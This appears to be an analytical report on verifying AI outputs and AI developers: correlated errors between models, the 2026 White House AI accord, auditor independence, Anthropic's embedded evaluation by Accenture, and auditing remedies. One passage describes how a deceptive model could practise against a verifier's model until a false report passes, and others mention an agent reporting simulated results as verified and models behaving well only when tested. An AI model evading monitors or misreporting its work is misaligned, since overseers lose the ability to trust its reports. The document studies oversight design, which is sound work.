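The closest evidence comes from *Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents* (Wang, Wen and colleagues, 2026), which studied 95 failed attempts by teams of AI agents to answer questions or write software. The mistake that caused the failure typically occurred about a fifth of the way through. In 72% of the attempts, evidence of the mistake appeared in the record before the failure, and in 88% of those cases no agent acted on it. One agent noted that its distances were "simulated" but still reported the gyms it had found as verified.

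The researchers looked only at failures, leaving out every attempt in which an agent caught the mistake in time, so the 88% is not a miss rate. An AI model also did the labelling, and no person has checked it yet. Most of the attempts lasted a few dozen steps at most, far fewer than a year of bookkeeping involves. The study does suggest that a verifier should look for evidence that contradicts a report, since such evidence often exists. But it did not compare vendors, so it is unclear whether an agent from another company would have been more likely to act on that evidence.

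The experiments also did not include a deceptive model. Their models made unintentional mistakes, which occur wherever the model is weak. A deceptive model could hide something where the verifier is weak. If it can run a copy of the verifier's model, it can also try different wordings until one passes. If the verifier misses 5% of attempts and the attempts are independent, ten attempts give a 1 − 0.95¹⁰ ≈ 40% chance that at least one passes.

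Using another vendor would give a verifier only limited protection against a dishonest reporter who practises on the verifier's model, because the reporter can usually buy access to that vendor's model too. It would help more if the reporter did not know which model the verifier used. When audit firms publish which models they use, clients and regulators can spot an overlap, but a dishonest reporter also learns which model to practise on.

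### What a change of vendor buys

The clearest gain comes from not having a model check its own work. In the medical experiment, a model accepted about 71% of its own wrong answers and, very roughly, 53% of other models' wrong answers. If 10% of reports were wrong, using a different model as the checker would cut the share of all reports that are wrong and accepted from 7.1% to about 5.3%, which is worthwhile but still leaves more than half of the errors undetected.

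Switching from one company's model to a similar one from another company probably adds less. Sharing a developer raised agreement on wrong answers by only 2 to 7 percentage points in the largest study. The nine judges overlapped heavily, although nearly every pair came from different vendors. The best reason to expect more from changing vendors is the low overlap that Peng and colleagues found among three leading models, at least when the verifier has a clear requirement to check.

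The particular models a reporter and verifier use may matter more than whether those models come from the same vendor. Correlations between pairs of Kohli's judges ranged from 0.16 to 0.60. If two models are each wrong 5% of the time, one would be wrong on 20% of the other's errors at the lowest correlation and 62% at the highest. *Inferred Generative-Process Diversity Predicts Correlated Failure Across Language Models* (2026) argues that anyone auditing for shared failure should measure how similarly the models behave and check the result against real failures. The most direct test of a verifier would be to put known errors into reports written by the reporter's model and count how many the verifier accepts.

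## Who is available to check the AI developers themselves?

AI developers make claims about their own products that other people have to rely on. For example, a developer may report that its model refuses to help build biological weapons, or that its safeguards stop the model from breaking into other companies' computers. Because the developer is reporting on its own product, it needs a verifier with no stake in the answer. In late 2026, six developers each promised to hire one by the same date.

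### What the developers have promised

On 29 September 2026, President Trump and executives from Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. "Super intelligence" is the administration's new term for AI. *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* (Mascellino, 2026) reports that the accord is two pages long and creates no new regulatory requirements.

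Webindia123's *Trump-Tech czars sign "morally binding" accord on super intelligence* (2026) describes the accord's "four layers of controls and audits". Each company must monitor its models for dangerous abilities and unintended hacking, and have an internal team check that the monitoring works. It must also bring in an independent external auditor or evaluator to assess whether the controls work as intended. An independent committee of the board then receives all the reports and makes sure the company fixes any problems.

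This closely follows financial reporting, which has internal controls, internal audit, an outside auditor and an audit committee. But financial reporting also has detailed rules to keep the outside auditor independent, such as the EU's list of banned services. The accord seems to contain little about independence beyond the words "independent" and "external".

Desai (2026), in *Schellman CEO*, points out that the accord does not define who is qualified to do the assessments, what independence requires or how to handle conflicts of interest. Two developers could therefore keep the same promise with assessments of very different rigour. Avani Desai runs Schellman, a security assessment firm that sells AI assurance and could gain from stricter rules, but she is right that these definitions are missing. The accord also seems to leave open who pays the auditor, how much the auditor may see and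 whether anyone outside the company will read the findings.

*White House says AI labs will hire auditors to 'monitor model safety'* (Stan, 2026) reports that the companies agreed on dates in December. By 31 December 2026, each of the six (with SpaceX in place of xAI) will form an internal safety team, hire an external auditor and announce a roadmap for technical safety controls. By 31 January 2027, each will have minimum internal standards for those controls and aim to hold a board committee meeting to review compliance. The auditors have no deadline for finishing their work.

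The dates became public on 3 December, four weeks before the first deadline, which is probably too little time for a firm with a conflict to wind down its other work. The companies will also hire their auditors a month before the deadline for the standards that the auditors will presumably check. A financial auditor compares accounts with standards written by an outside body. Under the accord, a company may write its own standard, so it can make the audit easier to pass by promising less.

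Duball reported in *White House, major AI developers reach 'morally binding' safety commitments* that nobody has announced a way to enforce the accord. Trump called it "morally binding" and said it is very hard for outsiders to get into such complex models. Basu (2026), in *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition*, summed up the terms as "press ahead, project optimism and police yourselves". *The Joint Commitment on Frontier AI Is an Innovative Solution* (Londono, 2026), written for the libertarian Cato Institute, was more positive about the accord and described it as a path towards a standard for self-regulation, though it left some questions unanswered.

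Illinois's SB 315, signed in July 2026, requires large frontier developers to have an independent audit every year from 2028, according to the law firm Morrison Foerster. The law is probably a more dependable source of demand for audits than a voluntary accord, which companies can abandon more easily. Its 2028 start also gives potential auditors another year to prepare.

### Who could do the work

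Eight months before the accord, *Frontier AI Auditing* (2026) called for rapid growth in the number of audit providers. It proposes that auditors examine a developer's whole organisation, including how it uses its models internally, protects its information and makes safety decisions. It describes four AI Assurance Levels, with higher levels giving more confidence in the findings. It recommends the lowest level as a baseline for all frontier developers and the second as a near-term goal for the most advanced.

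Few organisations can do all of this, and those that could do part of it have different strengths and conflicts.

| Type of verifier | Who pays | Usual access | Main conflict |
|---|---|---|---|
| Non-profit evaluators | Mostly donors | Limited time with a model, on agreed terms | Need the developer's goodwill |
| Government institutes | Taxpayers | Mostly voluntary agreements | Governments also buy and promote AI |
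| Accounting firms | The company they assess | Set by contract | Sell other services, some with the developers |
| Security assessors | The company they assess | Set by contract | Want repeat business |

#### Non-profit evaluators

METR, a Californian non-profit that measures what AI models can do without human help, is probably the best-known independent evaluator. In 2024 it received $17 million through the Audacious Project, which pools money from large donors. METR has said that it takes no payment from developers for its evaluations, although some have given it free use of their models. This avoids the conflict of interest that comes from depending on clients' fees, but METR still needs the developers' cooperation. When it tested OpenAI's GPT-5 in 2025, it had access to the model for four weeks before release, and OpenAI's legal and communications staff had to approve the report before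 publication.

Even a willing developer has trouble giving outsiders full access. Evaluators usually send their test questions to a model through the developer's own servers, so the developer can read the questions and could train its next model to answer them well. An evaluator could keep its questions secret by running its own copy of the model, but developers almost never provide one because a leak would expose their most valuable asset.

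MINT Research's *Frontier AI Oversight and Governance* (2026) describes a pilot that partly solved this problem. AVERI, a research institute that works on AI auditing, tested Google's Gemini on questions that Google could not see. Each side hid agreed parts of its code from the other, and the hardware produced evidence of which software was running. AVERI still had to trust Google for part of the process, and the pilot could not verify everything. The method protects the evaluator's questions but does not help an evaluator find out how a developer makes decisions.

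#### Government institutes

Public bodies can test AI models without relying on fees or donations. Britain's AI Security Institute grew out of a taskforce that received an initial £100 million in 2023, and it has tested leading models before their release. In 2024 its American counterpart, now called the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, signed testing agreements with OpenAI and Anthropic. Both institutes have relied mainly on developers' voluntary cooperation. They also set their own priorities, so a company cannot hire either to meet the December deadline.

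Governments have conflicts of interest too, even though their auditors' income does not depend on the verdict. In 2025 Britain signed agreements with Anthropic and OpenAI to explore using their products in public services. A damaging report from its institute about one of those products could embarrass the ministers who had promoted the product, and a public official's career might depend on the verdict.

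#### Accounting firms and security assessors

The Big Four have far more staff than any specialist evaluator and long experience of checking whether companies' controls work. EY was promoting this kind of service within two days of the signing, when its paper *From Artificial Intelligence to Super Intelligence* (Depa, Vanvaria and colleagues, 2026) recommended independent assurance as one way for companies to build trust in AI. *What boards need to know about the White House Accord* (Smith, Link and colleagues, 2026) followed in November with advice on how boards could oversee AI more actively.

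Several of the Big Four have business alliances with model vendors, and some also audit the developers' accounts. EY has long audited Alphabet, Google's parent, as well as Meta, and PwC has long audited Nvidia. A firm can sometimes provide other kinds of assurance to a company it audits, but the extra fees give it more to lose from a harsh verdict on safety.

The firms' experience also suits some parts of the job better than others. Checking that a developer followed its own testing procedure is close to ordinary assurance work, but it takes different skills to find out whether a model behaves well only when it detects that it is being tested. Desai argues that AI assurance needs both technical evaluators and assurance professionals, and that neither background qualifies someone to assess every part of an AI system.

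Security assessors such as Schellman and A-LIGN have a similar problem. In 2025 Schellman certified Anthropic under ISO 42001, an international standard for how organisations manage AI. This certification does not establish that Anthropic's models are safe. If Anthropic hired Schellman to meet the accord, Schellman would be assessing a company that already pays it for other work.

Accountants and technical testers have started to combine their services. Desai describes a joint offering from the accountants' body AICPA and AIUC, an AI certification and insurance company. It pairs a SOC 2 examination, a common check of a service company's security controls, with quarterly technical tests of the company's AI agents. Repeated testing makes sense because an AI system can change much faster than a company's accounting system. But testing particular agents is a much smaller job than auditing a frontier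 developer.

### Anthropic pays Accenture to evaluate it

Anthropic chose an outside evaluator before it signed the accord. On 18 September, Anthropic's *Partnering with Accenture on embedded evaluation* (2026) announced that people from Accenture, a large consultancy, would work inside Anthropic to evaluate its models. (Accenture began as Arthur Andersen's consulting business and broke away in 2000, before the Enron scandal.) Faculty, Accenture's specialist AI business, will lead the work. It will attack models to find weaknesses, test their safeguards and assess their alignment, meaning whether they behave as their developer intended.

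The evaluators will have access comparable to an employee's. According to Anthropic, this lets embedded evaluators watch models during training, follow decisions about how to build and release them, and speak directly to staff. They can also report incidents and check whether a company is keeping its safety commitments. An evaluator who gets only a few weeks with a finished model cannot tell, for instance, whether the developer ignored a warning from its own staff.

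Anthropic and Accenture each expect to invest at least $1 billion in this kind of work over five years. Anthropic's share averages at least $200 million a year, almost 12 times METR's whole grant from the Audacious Project. If we assume, for illustration, that one evaluator costs $500,000 a year including computing, $200 million would pay for 400 of them. The arrangement could increase the supply of evaluators considerably, although training people for such new work takes time.

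Anthropic admits that there are no standards for what embedded evaluators should see or how they should report their findings, and "no settled system for funding independent evaluation". Stanciuc (2026), in *Anthropic is funding its own independent evaluator*, reports that Anthropic will fund the work directly. In the same announcement, Anthropic said that pooled or government funding would be better, but that neither exists yet. This criticism of its own arrangement is unusually frank for a company, but Accenture's evaluators will still depend for their funding on the company they evaluate.

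#### The other business between them

The evaluation money is probably not the largest conflict. Even if Accenture received all of the $200 million, this would be only 0.3% of its annual revenue of about $70 billion, far below IESBA's 15% threshold for fees from one audit client. A small non-profit with the same contract would depend almost completely on Anthropic.

Accenture has more to lose in its other business with Anthropic. In December 2025 the companies formed a joint business group to train about 30,000 Accenture staff. PYMNTS's *Anthropic and Accenture Team to Help Businesses Deploy AI* quotes Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, calling the accompanying rollout of Claude Code, Anthropic's programming tool, "our largest ever deployment". Anthropic also announced a joint offering to help companies' technology chiefs adopt AI, products for regulated industries such as banking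 and healthcare, and a joint investment in a centre inside Accenture that designs products based on Claude. Accenture advertises a "ready-made bench of Claude experts" and a security platform that it launched with Anthropic.

Accenture will therefore test the safety of models that it also sells. If its evaluators discovered that Claude could leak confidential documents, Accenture's consulting clients would want to know why the firm had recommended Claude, and some might cancel projects. The risk of losing that business could weaken the testing even if the evaluators did not intend to help Anthropic, because their managers could give them less time or a narrower task.

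An American financial auditor could not take on a client under these conditions. The SEC's Rule 2-01 bars direct business relationships between an auditor and its audit client, except when the auditor sells the client professional services or buys from it as an ordinary consumer. Jointly developing and selling products falls outside these exceptions. The rule does not apply to Accenture, which does not audit companies' accounts.

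Accenture has two points in its favour. Its reputation with thousands of other clients could suffer badly if it approved a model that later caused serious harm. It also does not depend on Claude alone. TechInformed notes that Accenture announced a partnership with OpenAI eight days before the one with Anthropic, so it has another developer's products to sell if Claude performs badly. But that partnership would be a conflict of interest if OpenAI wanted Accenture as its auditor. The Big Four have the same problem in financial auditing.

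### Who counts as independent?

On the day of the Accenture announcement, more than 100 researchers and heads of organisations published an open letter, the AI Evaluator Forum's *Minimum Conditions for Embedding Evaluators* (2026). They welcomed the developers' interest in embedded evaluators but set conditions. Developers should not own or govern the organisations that evaluate them or do other significant business with them, and no payment should depend on the findings. Evaluators should control what they write, and developers should remove only sensitive information from it, within a fixed time. Funding and legal protection should let evaluators publish bad news without fear of retaliation.

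Anthropic's arrangement meets some of these conditions. Anthropic does not own Accenture, and it offers access comparable to an employee's, though the letter's standard is the access of highly privileged employees. According to the letter, developers should also use several evaluation organisations with different views. Accenture is only the first to join Anthropic, so others could follow. But the arrangement clearly fails the condition on other commercial business. Anthropic also pays Accenture directly, so it is unclear what would protect the funding after an unwelcome finding. Aswad (2026), in *Frontier AI and Independent Evaluations*, likewise questioned whether Anthropic's approach would create meaningful oversight.

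Some signatories of the letter run or work for evaluation organisations, including Transluce, FAR.AI and METR. They signed in a personal capacity, but their organisations could compete with Accenture for this work. A ban on other commercial business would probably exclude large consultancies more often than small non-profits.

Assurance firms want different rules. Desai calls for minimum qualifications, published methods, independent quality reviews and, where appropriate, accreditation. Assessors would also disclose their commercial relationships with a developer and document how they manage conflicts. A firm that sells many other services can do both without giving any of them up. Federal News Network's *I audit tech companies for a living* (2026), a commentary associated with A-LIGN, also calls for rules, arguing that a credible audit market protects careful auditors from being undercut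 by careless ones.

A-LIGN sells assessments, so it has an interest in keeping out cheaper rivals. The argument for a minimum standard is still sound, because AI assurance, like a financial audit, is a credence good, meaning buyers can't easily judge its quality even after paying for it. Without a minimum standard, a developer could pick the cheapest or most lenient assessor and still truthfully say it had hired an outside auditor.

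Each side's proposed rules suit its own kind of organisation. Big firms would find it hard to comply with the letter's ban, while formal accreditation could be slow and expensive for a small team of researchers. The letter's condition on commercial business is closer to the rules for financial auditors than disclosure alone would be. But if the accord adopted both sets of rules at once, very few verifiers might be eligible at first.

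#### Effective altruism and the evaluators

Critics of the non-profit evaluators worry more about the evaluators' beliefs than about their fees. Many people in the field have ties to effective altruism, a movement that tries to work out how to do the most good and often treats an AI catastrophe as one of the greatest risks. In March 2024 VentureBeat reported that some staff at NIST, the American standards agency, objected to the expected appointment of Paul Christiano to its new AI safety institute. They feared that his links to the movement would compromise the institute's objectivity. The government still appointed Christiano, who had founded the research centre from which METR grew.

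The movement also has links to the developers. Dustin Moskovitz, one of its largest funders, was an early investor in Anthropic, and METR's founder, Beth Barnes, used to work at OpenAI. Critics can therefore suspect the same evaluators of exaggerating the dangers of AI and of being too close to the people who build it. Such closeness would count as a familiarity threat under IESBA's code.

METR refuses payment for evaluations, which addresses the concern about fees but not the one about beliefs. The open letter addresses beliefs better by asking developers to use several organisations with different views and to let them publish their disagreements. Its signatories also disagree widely. They include Arvind Narayanan, a computer scientist who doubts many predictions of AI catastrophe, and Daniel Kokotajlo, who is known for making such predictions.

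An evaluator's bias affects how far its verdict can be trusted. Suppose, for illustration, that 10% of models are unsafe. A wary evaluator flags nearly all of them, but also many safe ones. A lenient evaluator rarely flags a safe model but misses many unsafe ones.

| | Wary evaluator | Lenient evaluator |
|---|---|---|
| Unsafe models it flags | 95% | 60% |
| Safe models it flags | 30% | 2% |
| Chance that a model it passes is unsafe | 0.8% | 4.3% |
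| Chance that a model it flags is unsafe | 26% | 77% |

Someone who wants to rely on a clean report should prefer the wary evaluator, because a model that passes its tests is much less likely to be unsafe. But about three-quarters of its warnings are false alarms, and people might learn to ignore them. A developer that mainly wants a quick, favourable report would prefer the lenient evaluator, and the accord seems to let the developer choose.

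### Evaluators that use the developers' models

Evaluators can also share an AI developer's blind spots if they use its models in their work. Tens of thousands of Accenture's software developers use Claude Code, but it is unclear whether the embedded evaluators will use Claude to write or grade their tests of Claude.

The best-documented example of such overlap is in Inspect, a free program for testing AI models that Britain's AI Security Institute publishes. Inspect can use one model to grade another's answers, but according to its 2025 documentation, the model under test grades its own answers if the user does not choose a grader. Jin and colleagues found that models can grade their own mistakes leniently, so this default could make a model look much better than it is.

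The institute was also an early user of Petri, a testing tool that Anthropic released in 2025. In Petri, one AI model questions another to look for bad behaviour, and a third scores the conversation. Users can choose the models that question and score, so they can avoid having Claude judge Claude. But Anthropic designed the test, including the default list of behaviours to look for, so an evaluator who relied on it alone could miss problems Anthropic had not thought of.

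## Which remedies from auditing could work for AI verifiers?

Most published proposals for independent checks on AI concern the companies that develop AI models. Few seem to cover ordinary companies that use AI to prepare their accounts and whose auditors use AI to check them. Remedies from auditing could help in both cases, but some would work differently because the market for AI models differs somewhat from the market for audits.

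### How far the comparison holds

In both markets, a few suppliers take most of the money, newcomers face high costs and buyers find quality hard to judge.

But an audit firm is itself the verifier, whereas a model vendor only supplies one. Ten good new audit firms would give companies ten more auditors to choose from, while ten new AI verifiers running on OpenAI's models might all repeat the mistakes of a company that also used OpenAI. Ghanem (2026) makes a similar point in *Builder, Defender, Breaker*. The engineering standard for software verification calls for technical, managerial and financial independence, but two organisations can have all three and still share blind spots because they license the same model.

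A verifier can also change models much faster than a company can change auditors. A new auditor has to win a tender, end any conflicting work and learn the business. A verifier can send the same contracts to another vendor's model in an afternoon, though it should test that model before relying on it.

The most useful difference is that a verifier can measure overlapping errors in advance. An auditor's bias usually becomes visible only after the audit. For AI models, Ghanem proposes a ratio:

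ρ = miss rate on the reporter's own errors ÷ miss rate on errors from an unrelated source

To calculate ρ, a tester could give the reporter's model old contracts with known answers, collect its mistakes and count how many the verifier accepts. The tester would then do the same with errors that people planted. If the verifier misses 20% of the model's errors and 5% of the planted ones, ρ is 4. A ratio of 1 means the verifier and the model fail independently.

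A measurement of the overlap between two models goes out of date when either model changes. Kuai and colleagues warn against treating overlap as permanent. *Frontier AI Auditing* recommends that an audit's conclusions expire when the model version or another key assumption changes, and such a measurement could expire the same way.

### When the vendor has a stake in the verdict

A vendor that earns ordinary fees from both the reporter and the verifier usually has no reason to prefer one verdict, unless the reporter is one of its largest customers. If a company pays a vendor $300 million a year and an honest report would bankrupt the company, the vendor would probably lose far more from that report than it earns from the verifier.

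The vendor would have to make its model more lenient for a particular verifier to protect its customer. That would be hard to hide from the vendor's staff and could ruin the vendor if it came out, so an unintended bias seems more likely. *Play Favorites* (2025) compared nine AI judges with human experts on more than 5,000 answers. Some models, including GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet, systematically gave higher scores to their own answers and those of related models. These models are old now, but a newer model with the same bias would favour its vendor's customers without anyone intending it.

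A vendor could also pressure a verifier by cutting off its access. *Frontier AI Auditing* says that AI companies' terms of service can make researchers fear losing their accounts for good-faith testing, and recommends legal and contractual protection. A verifier that relies on one vendor would need similar protection.

Another possible safeguard, which nobody seems to have proposed for AI, is a limit like IESBA's threshold for audit fees from one client. It could bar a vendor from supplying the verifier if the reporter provided more than a set share of the vendor's revenue. The vendor would have to disclose that share, since outsiders cannot calculate it.

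### Disclosing the models on both sides

An overlap has to be known before anyone can deal with it, so the reporter and verifier would each need to list the models they used, with the version and the task. Guidance for organisations that test AI models already covers part of this. *Automated Evaluation of Large Language Models* (2026), from the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science, a group of nine countries and the EU, asks evaluators to record the model version and provider and to keep full logs, including those of any AI judge. The provider matters because two companies can run the same model with different settings and get noticeably different performance.

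Other proposals focus on financial ties. *Frontier AI Auditing* suggests public registers of auditors' affiliations and financial stakes. *What information should AI evaluators share?*, from Canada's innovation department (ISED), asks evaluators to describe the model they tested and disclose potential conflicts of interest. The AI Evaluator Forum's AEF-1 standard requires evaluators to disclose conflicts, and SecureBio, which tests models for biological risks, has adopted it. Adding the vendor of the verifier's own model to these disclosures would be a small step.

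Disclosure would fail if a company did not know which model its accounting software used, so suppliers would have to tell their customers. Vendor names also show only part of the overlap between models. Ghanem suggests that developers disclose how much their training data overlap, because models from different vendors may have been trained on much of the same public text and code.

Publishing everything would also tell a dishonest reporter which model to practise on. The two sides could instead give their lists to the regulator in confidence, and the verifier could publish its list after finishing the work. But if the verifier planned to use the same model the next year, the reporter would have a year to practise on it.

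### Barring the reporter's vendor

A stricter rule would bar a verifier from using any vendor that the reporter uses. Ghanem comes close by requiring the system that writes software and the system that checks it to use different models, but both models could come from the same vendor. The table shows what options a full ban would leave in an imaginary market with five vendors.

| Vendors the reporter uses | Vendors left for a verifier | Possible pairs for two verifiers on different vendors | Chance that the ban removes the best vendor |
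|---|---|---|---|
| One | 4 | 6 | 20% |
| Two | 3 | 3 | 40% |
| Three | 2 | 1 | 60% |

The last column assumes that the reporter picks vendors at random. In practice it will probably pick those with the best models for the work, so the ban would remove the best vendor every time, much as companies lose the strongest auditors by hiring them as consultants.

A ban can therefore make the check worse. Suppose the best model misses 5% of planted errors and comes from the reporter's vendor. If ρ is 2, it misses 10% of the reporter's errors. The best permitted model has no overlap with the reporter, but it is less capable and misses 15%. The ban then increases the errors that get through by half. It would reduce them only if the overlap pushed ρ above 3.

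How much a ban would weaken verification depends on the task. Lu and colleagues found that larger models were generally more accurate verifiers. But in *Cross-Model Disagreement as a Label-Free Correctness Signal* (2026), a checker of the same size from a different model family did as well as a much stronger checker on multiple-choice exam questions. Stronger checkers had an advantage on open-ended trivia questions. A ban would probably do the most harm when the verifier needs knowledge that the reporter's model lacks.

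*Frontier AI Auditing* addresses the same dilemma for individual auditors. Many AI experts own shares in AI companies, and excluding them all could leave too few auditors. It therefore proposes barring only lead auditors from owning shares in the company they audit, and letting other shareholders take part if they disclose their holdings. It also suggests letting people who recently left an AI company do narrow technical work as subcontractors where a long waiting period would exclude too many people.

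A similar compromise might work for models. A model from the reporter's vendor could flag problems in a report, but its approval alone would never clear it. If a report had to pass both models in the example, at most 10% of the reporter's errors would get through, and only 1.5% if the two models' misses were independent. Requiring both approvals would also produce more false alarms. If each model wrongly rejects 2% of good reports, up to 4% would need another look.

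Regulators could also limit the verifier's measured miss rate and leave the choice of vendor open. *A Model-Conditional Audit of Decision-Valid Quotienting for Repeated LLM Verifiers* (2026) uses a related principle to decide which AI verifier to consult next. In its method, a verifier's value depends only on the information it adds to what earlier verifiers provided, and a different vendor's name does not count as proof of independence. A limit seems better than a ban when someone can measure the miss rate, but a ban is easier to enforce.

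### Rotating vendors

*A Plan to Fund Independent Assessments of General-Purpose AI* (Koivula and Tlaie, 2025) proposes that assessors who work with a single AI company rotate after a set period, as auditors of listed British companies do, so that they don't become dependent on the company. Rotating the vendor of the verifier's model would extend this idea, but it would address shared errors rather than dependence.

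Rotating vendors would help most with errors that stay in the accounts for years. If a company misreads a ten-year lease, a verifier that keeps the same model may miss the error every year. If the verifier instead used three vendors' models in turn, one each year, and each independently missed 40% of such errors, only 0.4³ = 6.4% of the errors would survive all three years. More would survive in practice, because different vendors' models miss some of the same errors.

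Rotation would do little for an error that affects only one year, such as a sale recorded too early, unless the verifier went back over old accounts. But because switching models is cheap, the verifier could run a sample of this year's work through a second vendor's model straight away instead of waiting for the next rotation.

Changing models also makes results harder to compare. The International Network recommends using the same graders and criteria when comparing results over time. If a new model finds twice as many errors as the old one, the accounts may have got worse or the model may be better at finding errors. Running both models on the same accounts for one year would separate the two explanations.

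Rotation also does not create new vendors. In the British audit market, it mostly moved work from one Big Four firm to another. If there were five vendors and the reporter used three of them, a verifier that had to rotate and avoid those three would just alternate between the other two.

### Two verifiers on different vendors

The closest equivalent to a joint audit would be two verifiers that use different vendors and must both approve the report. The International Network suggests that evaluators consider using several AI judges and measure how often they agree. *Clean Scores, Buried Evidence, and Confident Wrong* (2026) reports that people increasingly recommend using several vendors to avoid relying on one, but it found that models from six labs tended to fail on the same questions. The size of the effect depended heavily on how the researchers scored the answers.

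Extra verifiers are much less useful when their failures are even modestly correlated. *Partially Correlated Verifier Cascades in LLM Harnesses* (2026) models a series of checks on work that is right half of the time, with each check catching 70% of errors. If the checks fail independently, 99.8% of the work that passes five of them is right. With a correlation of 0.3, the figure is 95.3%, which is still much better than with no checks but leaves about 20 times as many errors.

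Ghanem describes a study that repeated Knight and Leveson's experiment with AI coding agents, which wrote 48 programs to the same missile-interceptor specification. The programs often failed together, mostly where the specification was hard or ambiguous. A majority vote of three programs still cut the average number of failures from about 387 to 131.

Giving two verifiers different evidence may matter more than choosing them from different vendors. *Engineering Reliable Commit Gates for Agentic AI* (Zheng, Li and colleagues, 2026) tested this on changes that AI agents proposed to data systems, such as altering a database after someone had withdrawn the necessary approval. Two AI checks had to approve each change. The first read a copy of the records that could be out of date, and the second read either the same copy or one that was updated separately. The table gives the share of 849 unsafe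 changes that passed both checks.

| | Both checks use the same data | The second check uses a separate copy |
|---|---|---|
| Same model twice | 74.2% | 33.3% |
| Two different models | 62.9% | 22.9% |

Changing the data reduced wrong approvals by about 41 percentage points, compared with 11 for changing the model. But the verifiers were small models, and the researchers designed the tests around out-of-date records, so a separate copy was bound to help. The benefit did not appear in another test using companies' financial tables, where one of the two models rejected every answer. A separate source therefore seems to help only if the verifier is good enough to use it.

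The experiment suggests that, in an audit, two verifiers should not both rely on the company's own ledger. If one gets its evidence from customers and suppliers, it can find errors that rereading the ledger would not reveal.

### Pooled and public funding

With pooled funding, AI companies would no longer directly pay the verifiers who check them. Koivula and Tlaie want leading AI companies to pay into an AI Assessment Fund, which would choose and pay the assessors. Each company might contribute 0.05% of its capital spending on general-purpose AI, or about $10–50 million. An independent non-profit would run the fund, partly to avoid the competition-law problems that can arise when rivals pool money.

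Five companies paying $50 million each would raise $250 million a year, not much more than Anthropic expects to spend on embedded evaluation with Accenture. A voluntary fund would also depend on companies that could stop contributing after a bad report. *Frontier AI Auditing* lists other possible sources of funding, including compulsory levies, insurers, funds run by regulators and businesses that use AI in high-stakes work. It recommends none of them because there is little evidence on how well they work, but it calls for progress on alternatives by the end of 2026.

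A fund changes who pays the verifier, which may make the verifier more honest, as the changes in Gujarat did for pollution auditors. But a fund has no effect on blind spots if the verifier still uses the reporter's model.

A pooled fund to measure those blind spots would be a sensible use of the money, though nobody seems to have proposed one. Ten widely used models make 45 pairs, and every verifier that relies on one of those models needs much the same measurements. A shared body could test all the pairs on accounting tasks after each major update and publish the results, which would cost far less than having every audit firm repeat the tests.

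### A public verifier

A public body could do the checking itself, without taking fees from the company it checks. The government institutes in the International Network already test AI models, but they are small compared with the task. *Frontier AI Auditing* estimates that only a few hundred people work full-time on safety evaluation of frontier models, across public institutes and specialist non-profits. Britain's AI Security Institute has more than 100 technical staff and £66 million a year. *Frontier AI Auditing* includes government bodies among the possible auditors, but warns against relying on them alone for expertise, capacity and speed.

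American proposals give more of the work to industry. Rubio-Licht (2026), in *What AI labs' safety pledges still don't solve*, reports that Anthropic, Google and OpenAI were discussing a body to test advanced models before release. Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind suggested the idea, based on the Financial Industry Regulatory Authority, through which American brokers regulate themselves. OpenAI also backed a bill in the House of Representatives that would require developers to admit outside evaluators.

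Elon Musk suggested that rival companies test each other's models. Rivals have the skills, but they could gain from a damaging verdict, or go easy on each other in the hope of the same treatment. Miranda Bogen of the Center for Democracy and Technology, an advocacy group, told Rubio-Licht that outside testing could become a "checkbox exercise" unless it also comes with measurement standards and a duty to fix the problems it finds.

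None of these plans seems to include a public verifier with its own AI model. Training a leading model would cost far more than £66 million a year, and a much cheaper one would probably miss more errors. Also, if every company had to pass the same public model, any kind of error it missed would get through everywhere. A public body could probably do more good by keeping a secret collection of reports with known errors and using it to test other verifiers.

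### Open-weight models

Open-weight models are a cheaper option. A verifier can run one on its own computers, so the developer cannot see the questions, withdraw access or change the model halfway through an audit. A measurement of overlap also stays valid for longer, at least until the reporter changes its own model.

Some evidence suggests that open-weight models fail differently from closed models. Kuai and colleagues found fewer significant links between the errors of open and closed models than among the errors of closed models. This does not show that any particular open model is a good check on GPT or Claude.

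Running a model also takes skill. The International Network warns that evaluators who host models themselves may degrade their performance, for example through a faulty configuration or too much compression. It recommends comparing some results with published scores first. Licences can also limit what a verifier may use. *Clean Scores, Buried Evidence, and Confident Wrong* excluded a leading search component because its licence forbade commercial use, so a bank could not use it either.

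The openness also lets a dishonest reporter practise on its own copy without anyone noticing. A verifier could make this harder by keeping its choice of model secret and by privately training the model further on its own examples.

### Checks that use no AI model

The surest way to avoid sharing a model's mistakes is to use evidence that no model has interpreted. Auditors already confirm balances by writing to banks and check stock by sending people to count it. If a company's AI has recorded £5 million in an account that holds £3 million, the bank's reply will show the difference, whichever vendor supplied the AI. The auditor has to find the bank's address independently, because a dishonest manager could supply a false one. Letting an AI model count the stock from photographs would bring back the shared blind spots.

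Ordinary software with fixed rules can do some of this work too. Ghanem prefers such tools to AI verifiers wherever they cover the error, and the International Network asks evaluators to consider rule-based grading before they rely on an AI judge. In another experiment by Zheng and colleagues, a database rechecked every condition at the moment of each change and allowed no unsafe changes in 216 trials. When conditions changed just after the AI verifiers had checked them, every method that relied only on those verifiers let the same 12 unsafe changes through. An auditor who counts stock in October for accounts that end in December runs a similar risk.

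However, avoiding AI does not guarantee independence. *Independent Verification Paths Are Not Independent* (2026) describes two programs that checked a satellite catalogue. They used different programming languages and data structures and agreed on seven published counts, but three of the counts were wrong, one by more than a factor of four, because both programs used the same mistaken definitions of the catalogue's status codes. The researchers recommend checking every shared definition against the original source. Even then, their first correction misread two more codes.

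*The Specification as Quality Gate* (2026) argues that an AI code reviewer from another vendor shares fewer errors with the system that wrote the code, but still only compares code with code unless it has an outside statement of what the code should do. In an audit, the signed contract and the accounting standard provide that outside reference, so the verifier should read them itself rather than rely on the reporter's summary.

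These checks are slow, and people can make only a limited number. Choosing items at random is also inefficient. In a simulation from *Cheap Verifiers, Large Blind Spots* (2026), perfect checks on a random 40% of items lowered the remaining error rate only from 25% to 22%, because most of the checks went to items the AI verifier could already judge. Four verifiers with different blind spots lowered it to 14% but cost four times as much. An auditor could have people first check the items on which two models disagree. It would still need some random checks, because two models with the same blind spot will agree even when both are wrong.

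Some of the most important figures in a company's accounts are estimates that nobody can count or confirm, such as how much of a doubtful debt a customer will repay. Somebody has to judge these estimates, and their judgement may not be independent if they see the AI's answer first. Ghanem therefore recommends that human reviewers form their own view before they see the AI's.
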